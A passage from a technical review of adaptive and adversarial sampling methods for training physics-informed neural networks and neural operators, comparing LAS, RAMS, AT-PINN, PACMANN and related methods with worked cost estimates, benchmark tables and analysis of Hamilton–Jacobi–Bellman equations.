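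One reason is that sampling so many points in one or two dimensions leaves little for a search to find. Drawing 8,192 new points at each of 100,000 steps gives about 819 million points over a run. By the 3/p rule, that is enough for a 95% chance of hitting a region that covers four billionths of the domain. At every step, four or five points would land where the narrow spike at (0.5, 0.5) is above half its height.

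None of the nine equations has an isolated spike like that one either. Several have sharp fronts or fine structure, but the two five-dimensional problems have smooth solutions that vary across the whole domain. They are a reasonable test of whether adaptive sampling improves ordinary PINN training, but a weak test of whether it can find a small hidden failure.

LAS may also have done very little searching once the network was accurate. If the network stayed fixed and LAS ran for long enough with small steps, its points would settle into the density

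p(x) ∝ exp(r(x)² / β²)

where β controls how strongly they concentrate. Von Bargen and colleagues used β = 0.2. A place with a residual of 1 would then be about 70 billion times as dense as one with a residual of zero. With a residual of 0.2, it would be 2.7 times as dense, and with 0.02, only 1% denser. So after training has brought the residuals below about 0.02, LAS is almost the same as random sampling, which could explain why the two methods often had similar errors.

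RAMS and AT-PINN don't become less targeted in the same way, because their step length depends little or not at all on the size of the gradient. Von Bargen and colleagues tested neither method. They ran the adaptive methods they did test with the original settings, which other researchers had mostly chosen for training with Adam, so some might do better with settings chosen for SOAP.

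## How dimension and the size of the failure region change the comparison

Random redrawing did well in those tests partly because hundreds of millions of points leave few gaps in one or two dimensions. The same number of points leaves much larger gaps in ten dimensions, so a search that can climb towards a failure should have more of an advantage there. *PINNs failure region localization and refinement through white-box adversarial attack* describes its search as independent of the size of the failure region. AT-PINN's developers also claim that their method is independent of the problem's dimension.

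Both claims are roughly true of a single search that starts in the right place, but they don't account for how many searches it takes before one starts there.

### Counting starting points

A gradient search reaches a failure region only if it starts in the region's basin of attraction. Let b be the basin's share of the input domain's volume. A random starting point lands in the basin with probability b, so a 95% chance of success takes about 3/b starts, just as random sampling takes about 3/p samples.

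In the earlier example, the model fails inside a ball of radius 0.1, and inputs are uniform on [−1, 1]^d. We assume that the error rises towards the ball from any point within 0.5 of its centre and is flat beyond that. For the last column, we also assume that each search takes as long as 60 residual evaluations.

| Dimension d | Random draws | Search starts | Residual evaluations for the search |
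|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 380 | 14 | 840 |
| 3 | 5,700 | 45 | 2,700 |
| 5 | 1.8 million | 580 | 35,000 |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 1.2 million | 74 million |

The basin's radius is five times the ball's, so in d dimensions its volume is 5^d times as large, which is 25 times in two dimensions and almost ten million times in ten. At a million evaluations per second, the ten-dimensional search would take 74 seconds, compared with 139 days for random sampling.

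But the number of starts still grows exponentially with dimension. In twenty dimensions, the search would need about 10¹⁴ starts, more than the number of draws random sampling needs in ten. Even a basin of radius 1, which touches every face of the cube, fills only 0.25% of it in ten dimensions. The number of starts stays small only if the basin fills most of the domain, as it would if the error rose towards a single peak from every point.

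### When a search is cheaper

Suppose each search takes T steps and each step costs as much as c residual evaluations. The search then needs about 3Tc/b evaluations in total, and random sampling needs 3/p. The search is cheaper when

b/p > Tc

The table uses T = 20 and c = 3. Twenty steps of 0.02 move a coordinate by up to 0.4, just enough to bring a point from the edge of the basin to the edge of the ball. The value of c is illustrative, but it doesn't have to grow with the dimension, because automatic differentiation computes all the components of a gradient together.

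With these values, the search takes less computation than random sampling only if b/p exceeds 60. This ratio is 25 in two dimensions and 125 in three, so the search takes less computation from three dimensions up. Estimating gradients one coordinate at a time would raise Tc to 220 in ten dimensions, still far below the b/p of about ten million.

The result depends heavily on how far the slopes extend. If the basin's radius were only twice the ball's, the search would start to need less computation at six dimensions. At 1.2 times the ball's radius, that would not happen until 23 dimensions.

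Screening the starting points further reduces the number of evaluations. If the residual is noticeably higher inside the basin than outside it, one evaluation per candidate is enough to pick out a good starting point. The total is then about 3/b evaluations for screening plus one search. In two dimensions that is 14 + 60 = 74 evaluations, compared with 380 for random sampling. RAMS combined with RAR works this way. Screening works less well when other places have higher residuals than the basin's outer slopes.

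### Small regions usually have small basins

The claim about size holds if the failure region shrinks but its basin doesn't. In that case, halving the ball's radius to 0.05 multiplies the number of random draws needed by 2^d, or 1,024 in ten dimensions, and leaves the number of starts needed unchanged.

But a narrower peak usually has narrower slopes too. If the residual is exp(−k‖x‖²), every width is proportional to 1/√k. Raising k from 10 to 1,000 makes both the failure region and its basin ten times narrower, so the numbers of random draws and search starts needed both rise by a factor of about 10^d. The search keeps its advantage over random sampling, but the number of starts it needs still depends on the peak's size.

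The ratio of the two radii depends instead on two heights. The failure region ends where the residual falls to the threshold, which is a fraction τ of the peak. The basin ends roughly where the peak disappears into the model's background error, at a fraction n of the peak. For this shape,

basin radius / failure radius = √( ln(1/n) / ln(1/τ) )

With a background of 0.001 and a threshold at half the peak's height, the ratio is 3.2, and the search takes less computation than random sampling in four or more dimensions. Lowering the threshold to a tenth of the peak's height reduces the ratio to 1.7, and the search then takes less computation only in eight or more dimensions. The lower threshold counts more of the slope as failure, so random sampling is more likely to find a failure and the search adds less.

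### What the distance limit does

AT-PINN limits how far a search can move, so only some of the starting points in the basin can reach the failure region. With ε = 0.1, a search can move each coordinate by at most 0.1 after its random shift. It can therefore enter the ball in the example only if it starts within 0.1, in every coordinate, of some point in the ball.

In two dimensions, such points cover 3.8% of the square, compared with 20% for the whole basin, so a 95% chance of success takes 78 starts instead of 14. In ten dimensions, they cover about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ of the cube, and the same chance takes about 126 million starts instead of 1.2 million. The random shift makes no difference here, because a random point is still random after shifting.

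Later rounds let some searches continue, but the initial points never change. About 98 of the 500 initial points in the two-dimensional Poisson test would fall inside the basin in this example. In ten dimensions, the chance that any of 500 initial points falls inside it is about 0.1%. A ten-dimensional version of the test would need either far more initial points or new ones in every round.

The step size can also become too coarse in high dimensions. Sign steps of 0.02 leave each coordinate up to 0.02 from the peak, so the total distance can be up to 0.02√d. In ten dimensions that is about 0.06, which is within the ball's radius, but above 25 dimensions it can exceed the radius.

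### Flat surroundings and many peaks

If the error is flat up to the edge of the failure region, the basin is no larger than the region. Then b equals p, and the search takes 60 times as much computation as random sampling in any number of dimensions, because it computes all the extra gradients for points that have already failed or will never reach the failure region.

Density-based methods also need peaks with slopes that samples can land on. *DAS-PINNs* says that its uniform first samples are usually unnecessary if the peaks are broad, or if their locations are already known and can be built into the starting distribution. Otherwise, those samples have to land on the slopes by chance, just as a gradient search's starting points do.

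Many peaks cause a different problem. Suppose the error has one peak in every corner region of the cube, 2^d in all, and their basins divide the cube equally. Any single search will find a failure. Finding all of them takes longer, because later searches keep climbing peaks that earlier ones have already found. With K equal basins, the expected number of starts is

K (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K)

This gives about 130 starts to find all 32 peaks in five dimensions, 7,700 for the 1,024 peaks in ten, and around 15 million for the roughly one million peaks in twenty. If the basins differ in size, the number of starts needed depends mostly on the smallest one.

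### RAMS on the ten-dimensional bump

Ouyang and colleagues tested RAMS on the bump exp(−10‖x‖²) in up to ten dimensions. They trained one network on 20,000 fixed random points and another with 10,000 of the 20,000 points free to move. Every 500 training steps, for 160 rounds, RAMS picked 2,000 of the movable points and moved them for 100 steps.

In seven or more dimensions, the network with fixed points had a relative mean squared error close to 1, about the same as a network that always returns zero. With RAMS, the error stayed below 0.01 even in ten dimensions, so the typical error was less than 10% of the solution's size. Half of the test points came from a distribution centred on the bump, since uniform test points would almost all miss it.

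Random sampling failed at about the dimension one would expect from the number of points that fall near the centre of the bump. The bump is above 37% of its full height within 0.32 of its centre. On average, about 1,600 of 20,000 random points fall within that distance in two dimensions, ten in five dimensions, 1.6 in six and 0.2 in seven.

RAMS added little computation. Its 320,000 searches took 32 million gradients, while training used about two billion residual evaluations. If a gradient takes as much computation as three evaluations, the same effort could have tested 96 million random candidates, with about a one-in-three chance that any of them would land in the ball where the bump is above half its height.

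Ouyang and colleagues also measured the time each method needed to reduce the relative mean squared error to 0.001. For random sampling, they doubled the number of points until a run reached that error. This took more than 100 times as long in six dimensions as in two, and they did not test it in higher dimensions. For RAMS, they kept 20,000 points and increased the number of updates and steps. RAMS took about 3.5 times as long in six dimensions as in two, and about 6 times as long in ten.

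These figures compare each method with its own time in two dimensions, so they don't show which was faster. Even the smallest RAMS run trained on 20,000 points for about 15,000 steps, which takes as many residual evaluations as the random runs would use with 3,000 points. If random sampling needed fewer than 3,000 points in two dimensions, it was probably faster there. Much of RAMS's sixfold increase in time may also come from the equation rather than the search, because Δu has five times as many terms in ten dimensions as in two.

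The experiment compares RAMS only with fixed random points. *DAS-PINNs* and the subset simulation method of Gao and colleagues both made progress on the same ten-dimensional bump, so the result doesn't show that following the gradient beats fitting a density.

### Why the search could find this bump

The bump is extremely small but has very broad slopes. For a network that returns zero in ten dimensions, the residual is

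|200 − 400‖x‖²| exp(−10‖x‖²)

which is 200 at the centre. If the network's own errors produce a background residual of about 0.001, the bump's residual stands above the background up to 1.12 from the centre. That ball fills 0.8% of the cube, so about 80 of the 10,000 movable points start inside it. Its volume is about two million times that of the ball where the bump is above half its height, far above the ratio of 300 that 100 steps at three evaluations each would require.

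Plain gradient ascent would reach the centre only from points within a distance of 0.71. The residual falls to zero at that distance, then rises to a low outer ridge of about 0.1 at 0.77, where ascent from farther out would stop. Only one or two of 20,000 random points start within 0.71 of the centre.

Ouyang and colleagues' network learned the bump anyway, probably for two reasons. Adam's running average keeps a point moving for a few steps after the slope reverses, and the valley is only about two full steps inside the ridge. Retraining on the points that gather at the ridge also changes the residual, which can let points move inwards at the next update. Both could have happened many times over the 160 updates.

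It would be risky to assume that the computation RAMS needs would keep growing slowly beyond ten dimensions. In twenty, the outer ridge would be lower than the background of 0.001, and the slopes still above the background would fill about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of the cube. The chance that any of 10,000 movable points would start there is about 1 in 6,000. If the bump were centred in a corner of the ten-dimensional cube, only 1/1,024 of the ball around it would lie inside the domain, so both methods would have a correspondingly smaller target.

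### Searching over functions

Ouyang and colleagues also tested RAMS on a neural operator that solves

du/dx = exp(−6‖ξ − 0.5‖²) f(x, ξ)

where f is a sum of eight Chebyshev polynomials, and the vector ξ contains their coefficients, each between −1 and 1. The solution is close to zero unless all eight coefficients are fairly near 0.5. The ball of radius 0.5 around that point, from which they drew the test problems, covers about 0.006% of the possible coefficients.

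Ouyang and colleagues compared RAMS with DAS², a version of deep adaptive sampling for operators. RAMS needed 1,000 training samples to match DAS² with 25,000, and 2,500 to match it with 75,000. They describe this as about 3% of the samples, although the first comparison is 4%. A set of 1,000 uniform samples has about a 6% chance of containing any from the test ball, so the search must have moved samples a long way.

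Counting only training samples leaves out the computation used by the searches, but that computation doesn't cancel the saving. When RAMS moved random samples in the smaller run, it used up to 600,000 gradients, while training evaluated each of the 1,000 functions 15,000 times, for a total of 15 million evaluations. RAMS only has to move each sample toward a higher residual, whereas a flow has to learn the shape of the whole high-residual region before it can draw useful samples from it.

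The gains were smaller when the difficult functions were less rare. On a diffusion-reaction equation, Ouyang and colleagues trained on functions with correlation lengths between 0.1 and 0.8. On the roughest functions, the error was 0.08 with RAMS and 0.25 with random sampling, a reduction of about 70%. On the Poisson equation with varying conductivity, the gain was over 30% with 100 training functions and about 20% with 800. Smooth inputs like these are less difficult than the number of sensors suggests, because their neighbouring values can't vary independently.

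### PACMANN in up to five dimensions

Visser and colleagues write that PACMANN matches the best existing methods on low-dimensional problems and outperforms them on high-dimensional ones. The table gives its relative L2 errors, averaged over ten runs. The Navier–Stokes row shows the first of three velocity components. Hammersley points are fixed and evenly spread, much like Halton points.

| Problem | Inputs | Random redrawing | Best other method | PACMANN |
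|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers' | 2 | 0.40% | 0.11% (RAR) | 0.07% |
| Allen–Cahn | 2 | 0.42% | 0.28% (RAR-D) | 0.16% |
| Laplace, domain with a sharp corner | 2 | 0.49% | 0.47% (Hammersley) | 0.43% |
| Navier–Stokes | 4 | 0.50% | 0.49% (RAD) | 0.46% |
| Poisson | 5 | 11.47% | 11.69% (RAD) | 8.35% |

PACMANN had the lowest error on all five problems, but its advantage over random redrawing didn't grow with the number of inputs. It reduced the error by about 80% on Burgers' equation, 27% on the five-dimensional Poisson equation and 8% on one component of Navier–Stokes, and the two methods tied on another component. Some of the other methods did much worse in five dimensions, where RAR had an error of 62% and RAR-D 89%.

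The solution of the five-dimensional problem is the product of sin(πxᵢ) over the five coordinates, which has 32 equally large peaks and troughs. For a network that returns zero, the residual exceeds half its maximum on about 3% of the cube, so about a hundred random points are enough to find a point where it is that large. With 750 collocation points, there are about 23 for each peak or trough. The problem has no hidden failure region, so it is closer to the example with many peaks, where covering all of them is harder than finding one.

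Changing the points during training reduced the error more here than following the gradient did. The error was 40% with a fixed uniform grid and 83% with fixed Hammersley points. It fell to 11.5% with random redrawing and to 8.4% with PACMANN's gradient steps. The average PACMANN run took only about 5% longer than the average run with random redrawing.

PACMANN also did well on an inverse problem, where the task was to recover two constants in the Navier–Stokes equations from data on flow past a cylinder. Its errors in the constants were 0.03% and 0.53%, compared with 0.12% and 0.65% for random redrawing. RAR and RAD were less accurate than random redrawing on both. On the domain with a sharp corner, PACMANN had the lowest error in the solution, but RAD was more accurate on the solution's slope.

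Visser and colleagues chose PACMANN's step size and number of steps by the test error on Burgers' and Allen–Cahn. This favours PACMANN slightly and isn't possible when the solution is unknown. For every method, they also repeated runs that failed because of unlucky starting weights, so the averages don't show how often each method failed. On Burgers' equation with 10,000 points, training on fixed Hammersley points was slightly more accurate than any adaptive method, so in two dimensions, enough evenly spread points can make the search unnecessary.

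### Gradient methods from four to eight dimensions

Jeong and colleagues included redrawn random points in their comparison, which used a heat equation in four, six and eight dimensions. They raised the frequency of the solution to make the problem harder. Errors are percentages averaged over five runs of an eight-layer network.

| Dimensions | Random redrawing | RAD | R3 | Gradient attack | LAS |
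|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 17.6 | 67.5 | 65.0 | 13.2 | 6.9 |

Both gradient methods beat random redrawing in all three cases. In one and two dimensions, the gradient attack was usually worse than random redrawing, sometimes by a large margin, so the reversal fits the basin argument. But the advantage doesn't grow steadily with dimension. The attack's error was about a third of random redrawing's in four dimensions and about three-quarters in eight.

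Jeong and colleagues attribute the failures of RAD and R3 to the average residual, which both methods estimate from random points. They argue that an accurate estimate takes exponentially more points as the dimension rises. That is true when nearly all of the residual is in a region that shrinks as the dimension rises, but dimension alone doesn't make an average harder to estimate. In eight dimensions the standard deviations for RAD and R3 were about 40 percentage points, which suggests that some runs failed completely and others worked.

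Their additional experiments suggest that the training setup was another cause. After they searched for better settings and loss-term weights, RAD and R3 outperformed random redrawing. The number of layers also had a very large effect. With ten layers instead of eight, every method except LAS had an error of 100% in six and eight dimensions, and LAS averaged 31% and 35%, again varying widely between runs. A search can supply points from the right places, but the deeper network often failed to learn from them in these runs.

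## Retraining on the points that were found

Adding the points found by a search to the training set changes the loss that the network minimises, as redrawing the points does in RAD, because the region around the added points now contributes a larger share of that loss. If the network can't remove the residual everywhere, training will then reduce it in that region and increase it elsewhere.

A model with one adjustable number θ could have a residual of θ − 1 in a region that covers 1% of the domain and θ everywhere else, so no value of θ makes both zero. If a share w of the training points lies in the region, the loss is w(θ − 1)² + (1 − w)θ², which is lowest at θ = w.

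| Share of points in the region | Residual size there | Residual size elsewhere | Average squared residual over the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (uniform) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.018 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Uniform points give the lowest average, while an even split gives the lowest maximum but an average 25 times as high. A network flexible enough to satisfy the equation everywhere would avoid this trade-off, because a zero residual is best under any distribution of points.

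Many adaptive methods are designed to make this trade. *A Residual Guided strategy with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) describes averaging in the loss as a source of one of the most persistent failures of PINNs.

### Keeping old points and adding uniform ones

The simplest way to protect the rest of the domain during retraining is to keep the original points in the training set. Von Bargen and colleagues note that RAR preserves global coverage this way. AT-PINN also retrains on all the points collected so far and weights them equally.

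How much protection this gives depends on the share of uniform points, s. Squared residuals are never negative, so the training loss is at least s times the average over the uniform points, and that average is at most 1/s times the training loss. After twelve rounds on the two-dimensional Poisson problem, only 500 of AT-PINN's 12,000 points came from the initial set, so the average over them could be up to 24 times the training loss. (AT-PINN goes back to those 500 points to start new searches, but this only adds more high-residual points.)

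RAD's default settings draw half the points uniformly, so the factor stays at 2 however long training lasts. RAD also draws new uniform points at each update, whereas a network can overfit to 500 fixed ones. However, AT-PINN keeps its old high-residual points, which discourages earlier failures from coming back. RAD discards such points, so it can respond only after the residual has risen again.

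### The argument from Hoeffding's inequality

Li and colleagues give a statistical reason for adding high-residual points. They look at the gap between L, the average loss over the domain, and L̂, the average over N training points. Assuming that every residual lies between a and b, they apply Hoeffding's inequality:

P(|L − L̂| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2Nε² / (b − a)²)

They write that a larger range b − a makes this bound tighter, so adding high-residual points should help to shrink the gap. In fact a larger range makes the bound looser. With N = 1,000 and ε = 0.05:

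| Range b − a | Bound on the probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000000004 |
| 1 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1.9 |

No probability exceeds 1, so the last bound is useless. Getting the bound back to 0.013 with a range of 10 would take 100 times as many points.

The inequality doesn't really apply here anyway. It requires independent draws from the distribution that defines L, and a network that was fixed before the draws. AT-PINN selects its points for their residuals and then trains the network on them. Also, b has to cover the largest residual anywhere in the domain, so finding a higher residual doesn't change the true range. (The range should be that of the squared residual too, since that is what the loss averages.)

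The inequality does support lowering the peaks. On the Poisson problem, the largest residual fell from about 6,000 to about 3.5 over twelve rounds, so the range of the squared residual fell from 36 million to about 12. Measuring the average squared residual to within 1, with the same bound of 0.013, would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ fresh uniform points before the retraining and about 375 after it. Any retraining that lowers the peaks has this benefit, so it isn't a reason to prefer one way of choosing points over another.

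### Weighting the points by their density

Importance sampling, which DAS-R uses to make its loss estimate less noisy, is a sound justification for using targeted points. It draws points from a density q instead of the original density p, and weights the squared residual at each point x by p(x)/q(x).

In the earlier example, the residual is 10 on 1% of the domain and 1 elsewhere, so the average squared residual is 1.99. If half of 1,000 points fall in the small region, each point there gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each point elsewhere gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98.

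| Points | Expected average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.99 | 0.31 |
| Half in the region, no weights | 50.5 | 1.6 |
| Half in the region, weighted | 1.99 | 0.0003 |

The weighted squared residuals are 2.00 in the region and 1.98 elsewhere, so almost no noise remains. Toscano, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Variational Framework for Residual-Based Adaptivity in Neural PDE Solvers* that most adaptive schemes for PINNs leave these weights out, so they train under a deliberately biased distribution.

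The weights restore the original objective. In the one-number model, they would bring θ back to 0.01 and the residual in the small region back to 0.99. Weighting therefore suits someone who wants a low average and a better estimate of it, but it removes any extra emphasis on the worst places.

Weighting the points also requires a known sampling density that is above zero wherever the residual is nonzero. A normalising flow provides such a density, which is how DAS-R gets its weights. Gradient search doesn't, because many starting points can end up in the same place and AT-PINN then keeps only the worst of them. Even with a known density, a point from a rarely sampled region can get a very large weight. Drawing half the points uniformly prevents this, because the sampling density q is then at least half the uniform density p, so no weight p/q exceeds 2.

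In *Adaptive anisotropic composite quadratures for residual minimisation in neural PDE approximations*, Badia and Nori (2026) divide the domain into cells and apply a numerical integration rule in each, so every point has a weight that reflects the volume it represents. They estimate the error with a richer rule and bisect cells to reduce it. This concentrates points without random sampling or a change to the objective. They rebuild the cells only when the training loss drifts too far from a more accurate reference loss.

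Badia and Nori show that if the loss estimate is always within a fraction ε of the true loss, and the optimiser works perfectly, the trained network's true loss is at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times the lowest loss the network could reach. That factor is 1.2 for ε = 0.1 and 19 for ε = 0.9. When no training point lands near a spike, a network that returns zero has a training loss close to zero, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is too large to be useful. Badia and Nori acknowledge that no fixed set of points can keep ε small for every network, so they control it only for the networks that training reaches. In their tests, this narrowed the gap between the training loss and the reference loss.

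### From the average to the maximum

Sampling points by their residual r, without weighting them in the loss, changes the power of r that training minimises. Suppose the density of points is proportional to r^k and the loss is the average of r². Each location then contributes to the gradient in proportion to r^k times the gradient of r², which is proportional to the gradient of r^(k+2). So RAD with k = 2 and c = 0 effectively minimises the average of r⁴, as long as it updates the points often enough. That average depends more on the largest residuals than the average of r² does.

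Toscano and colleagues connect the average to the maximum in a different way. They let an adversary choose the density q that makes the average residual as large as possible, and subtract a penalty for moving away from the original density p:

max over q: ∫ r q dx − ε · KL(q‖p) = ε · log ∫ e^(r/ε) p dx

The best q is proportional to p·e^(r/ε). When ε is large, q stays close to p. When ε is small, nearly all the points go to the maximum. For the same example, with an average residual of 1.09 and a maximum of 10:

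| ε | Share of points in the region | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 48% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 99% | 5.4 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 9.5 |

The choice of ε should depend on how an error in the residual affects the solution. For some equations, the solution can have a large error even when the average residual is low.

### When a small average residual is not enough

Wang and colleagues studied Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equations, which describe the lowest expected cost of steering a randomly moving system from each state x at each time t. The dimension n is the number of state variables, so it can be large. Their main test problem was

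∂u/∂t + Δu − |∇u|² = 0, with u(x, T) = g(x)

where g is the cost of ending in state x at the final time T.

They measure the residual by its Lᵖ norm, the p-th root of the integral of |r|^p. Ordinary PINN training uses p = 2, and as p grows the norm approaches the maximum of |r|. For this equation, they prove that a small Lᵖ norm guarantees a small error in u and its slopes on any bounded region, if p is at least n/2 and the error in the final condition is small in a similar sense. They also state that for p up to n/4, the residual's norm can be arbitrarily small while the solution error is arbitrarily large, even if the final condition holds exactly. For the ordinary squared loss, this applies in eight or more dimensions.

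A change of variable shows how this can happen. Let v = e^(−u), and let s = T − t be the time remaining. If u has residual r, then v satisfies

∂v/∂s = Δv + r·v

so v spreads out like heat and grows wherever r is positive. In 100 dimensions, suppose r is 4,000 inside a ball of radius 1 and zero elsewhere. Heat would leak out of this ball at a rate of at most about 3,140, so v grows at a rate of at least 850. By s = 1, u at the centre is about −850 or lower, when the correct value is about 4.6. Yet the ball's volume is only 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰, so the integral of the squared residual is about 4 × 10⁻³³.

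Wang and colleagues' proof of the negative result uses a milder residual, proportional to |x|^(−0.7) near the origin, which doesn't seem to produce a large error in this equation. But the conclusion holds with the ball, because shrinking its radius a and raising the residual in proportion to 1/a² makes the error larger, while the integral of |r|^p goes to zero for every p below n/2.

The maximum residual gives a much better guarantee. If |r| is at most δ everywhere, v is wrong by a factor of at most e^(δs), so u is wrong by at most δT, plus any error in the final condition. With δ = 0.01 and T = 1, the error is at most 0.01 in any number of dimensions. But the guarantee holds only if δ is at least the true maximum, and a gradient search may find only a lower local maximum.

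### Training against the maximum

In 100 dimensions, Wang and colleagues repeated these steps 5,000 times:

1. Draw 100 random points in the domain and 100 at the final time.
2. Move each point uphill on its squared error for 20 sign steps of 0.05.
3. Update the network's weights once, using the average squared error at the moved points.
4. Discard the points.

The ordinary PINN in the comparison also drew new random points for every update, but didn't move them. The table shows relative errors.

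| Method | 100 dimensions: u | 100 dimensions: u and slopes | 250 dimensions: u | 250 dimensions: u and slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PINN | 3.47% | 11.31% | 6.74% | 17.51% |
| Best of three other methods | 3.05% | 9.53% | 6.72% | 17.52% |
| Adversarial training | 0.27% | 2.22% | 0.95% | 4.38% |

The search had to move both kinds of points. When it moved only the final-time points, the error in u in 100 dimensions was 2.79%. Searching too far also increased the error. With 20 steps of size 0.2 instead of 0.05, it was 8.8%, worse than with no search.

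Minimising a high power of the residual directly at random points did not work. The error was 2.42% with the fourth power, 54% with the eighth and 113% with the sixteenth. In an average of sixteenth powers, a point with half the largest residual contributes only 1/65,536 as much as the point with the largest, so most random points have almost no effect on the update. The search avoids this by moving all the points towards high residuals.

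The comparison gave every method the same number of weight updates, but adversarial training also computed 20 search gradients per point before each update. After 1,000 updates its error was 15.2%, compared with 6.2% for the ordinary PINN, but by 2,000 updates it had the lower error. The ordinary PINN's loss fell only from 0.098 after 1,000 updates to 0.041 at the end of training, so this run isn't an example of the extreme case in the theorem, where the loss vanishes and the error stays large.

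### Making the search affordable

*Tackling the Curse of Dimensionality with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Hu, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) reports that this training took 38 hours in 250 dimensions and more than five days in 1,000. The Laplacian Δu sums one second derivative per dimension, and both the search and the weight updates must differentiate through all of them.

Their method, stochastic dimension gradient descent (SDGD), uses a random selection of dimensions at each step and scales up the result to estimate the sum over all dimensions. For the HJB equation, they used 100 dimensions in each weight update and 10 in each search step. They used the same selection to estimate the residual and its gradient, which is faster but introduces a slight bias.

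| Dimensions | Method of Wang and colleagues | SDGD |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 38 hours, error 1.2% | 3.5 hours, error 0.6% |
| 1,000 | more than 5 days | 3.6 hours, error 0.6% |
| 10,000 | out of memory | 8 hours, error 4.9% |
| 100,000 | out of memory | 14 hours, error 4.9% |

The last two rows are less impressive than they look. Hu and colleagues built the final condition into the network by adding g(x) = ln((1 + ‖x‖²)/2) to its output. In very high dimensions, the squared length of a random test point is almost exactly the dimension d, so g is close to ln(d/2) and the exact solution is close to ln(d/2) + ln(3 − 2t). A network that learned nothing and returned g(x) at every t would have an error of about 10% in 1,000 dimensions, 8% in 10,000 and 6% in 100,000. The 0.6% error in 1,000 dimensions is therefore a real success.

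### Why high residuals call for smaller steps

Jeong, Seo and Hwang's 2025 NeurIPS paper gives a reason to be careful with worst-case training. Gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate η is below 2/λ, where λ is the steepest curvature of the loss. On the loss λθ²/2, for example, each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ, so |θ| grows without limit once ηλ exceeds 2.

Jeong and colleagues write the residual at x as a weighted sum of the features in a vector φ(x). When the loss is an average over uniformly sampled points, its largest curvature is at most twice the average of ‖φ(x)‖². When one point x* dominates the loss, the curvature is 2‖φ(x*)‖². If φ(x) has length 10 at x* and length 1 at the other 999 points, the limit on the learning rate is at least 0.91 with uniform weights but only 0.01 with all the weight on x*.

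By the theorem, this gap becomes very large in large networks if a few feature vectors are much longer than the rest and the point with the largest residual has one of the longest. The proof requires the tail index of the lengths to be above 2, but the measured values were below 2, which means that extreme lengths were more common than the proof allows. This probably doesn't matter much, since the average squared length can never exceed the largest squared length. The assumed link between large residuals and long feature vectors is more important, and it may not hold for every equation. The theorem also applies to plain gradient descent, while the experiments used Adam, which rescales its steps.

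The measurements mostly agree with the theory. On the Allen–Cahn equation, R3 and the gradient attack of Wang and colleagues led to steeper losses than random redrawing did.

### Adding noise to the search

Langevin adaptive sampling (LAS) moves every point once per training update, with a step uphill on the squared residual and a random nudge:

x ← x + (τ/2)·∇r(x)² + β√τ·z

Here τ is the step size, β sets the amount of noise and z is a standard Gaussian vector. In one and two dimensions, Jeong and colleagues used τ = 0.002 and β = 0.2. With these values, the noise typically moves each coordinate by 0.009 per update, while the uphill step is 0.001 times the slope. The noise is therefore larger unless the slope is above about 9. On a flat surface, the noise typically moves each coordinate by a total of 1 after 12,500 updates, and a run had 200,000.

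LAS points settle into a density proportional to exp(r²/β²). This is the adversary's best density in Toscano and colleagues' formula, with r² in place of r and ε = β². So if the points stay close to this density as the network changes, LAS trains against a softened maximum.

The noise made training somewhat more stable. With a four-layer network on the Allen–Cahn equation, doubling the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.002 increased the other methods' error but reduced LAS's. At 0.003 every method got worse, though LAS worsened less, and at 0.004 they all failed. Most methods became unstable at about 0.0022, so LAS widened the usable range by less than a factor of two.

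It made a larger difference in deeper networks. These are average errors on Allen–Cahn, in percent:

| Method | 8 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|
| LAS | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| RAD | 0.99 | 1.36 |
| Gradient attack | 0.76 | 10.95 |
| Random redrawing | 2.54 | 11.49 |
| R3 | 0.97 | 34.47 |

The theory explains only part of this. Under the theory, random redrawing should be the most stable method, but its error with ten layers varied so widely that some runs must have failed. RAD, which favours high residuals, hardly got worse.

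LAS also tends to put more points on broad peaks than on narrow ones of the same height. Jeong and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which one peak is 32 times as sharply curved as the other, and the broad peak gets 85% of the points. They consider this an advantage because broad peaks make training steadier, but it is a drawback for finding small failure regions. The imbalance grows with dimension. If the curvatures differed by the same factor in each of ten dimensions, the broad peak would get about 35 million times as many points.

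The LAS benchmarks do not include an HJB equation, which would be a demanding test. A large residual in a tiny region can ruin the solution of an HJB equation, and the noise that stabilizes LAS also makes its samples less likely to stay in such a region.

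## Surrogate models whose errors must be checked by a solver

Searching a PINN for failures takes fairly little compute because the residual can be evaluated without a known solution. A surrogate model usually learns from solved examples instead, and measuring its true error at a new input requires running the slow solver it replaces.

*Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (Sun, 2026) reports that one prediction on a two-dimensional flow problem took the surrogate 0.019 seconds and the solver 1.84 seconds. Running the solver for 1,000 searches of 50 steps each would therefore take about 26 hours, not counting the time to compute gradients. A search can either accept this running time or follow a signal that is faster to compute.

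| Signal | What the search needs | When the solver runs |
|---|---|---|
| The equation's residual | The equation, and derivatives of the model's output | Only on the chosen inputs |
| The gradient of the model–solver difference | A solver that provides gradients | At every step |
| The model's own uncertainty | Usually several trained models | Only on the chosen inputs |

### Choosing simulations by their residual

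Ouyang and colleagues used the residual to decide which simulations to run. Their surrogate was a DeepONet, a neural operator that takes an input function and a point (x, t) and returns the solution at that point. Automatic differentiation gives the derivatives of its output, so they could compute a residual even though the network trained only on solver data. They combined RAR with RAMS, which moves inputs uphill on the squared residual:

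1. Run the solver on an initial set of input functions, and train the network on the results.
2. Draw 1,000 new functions and keep the ones with the largest residuals.
3. Move these functions with RAMS.
4. Run the solver on the moved functions, add the results to the training set, retrain, and return to step 2.

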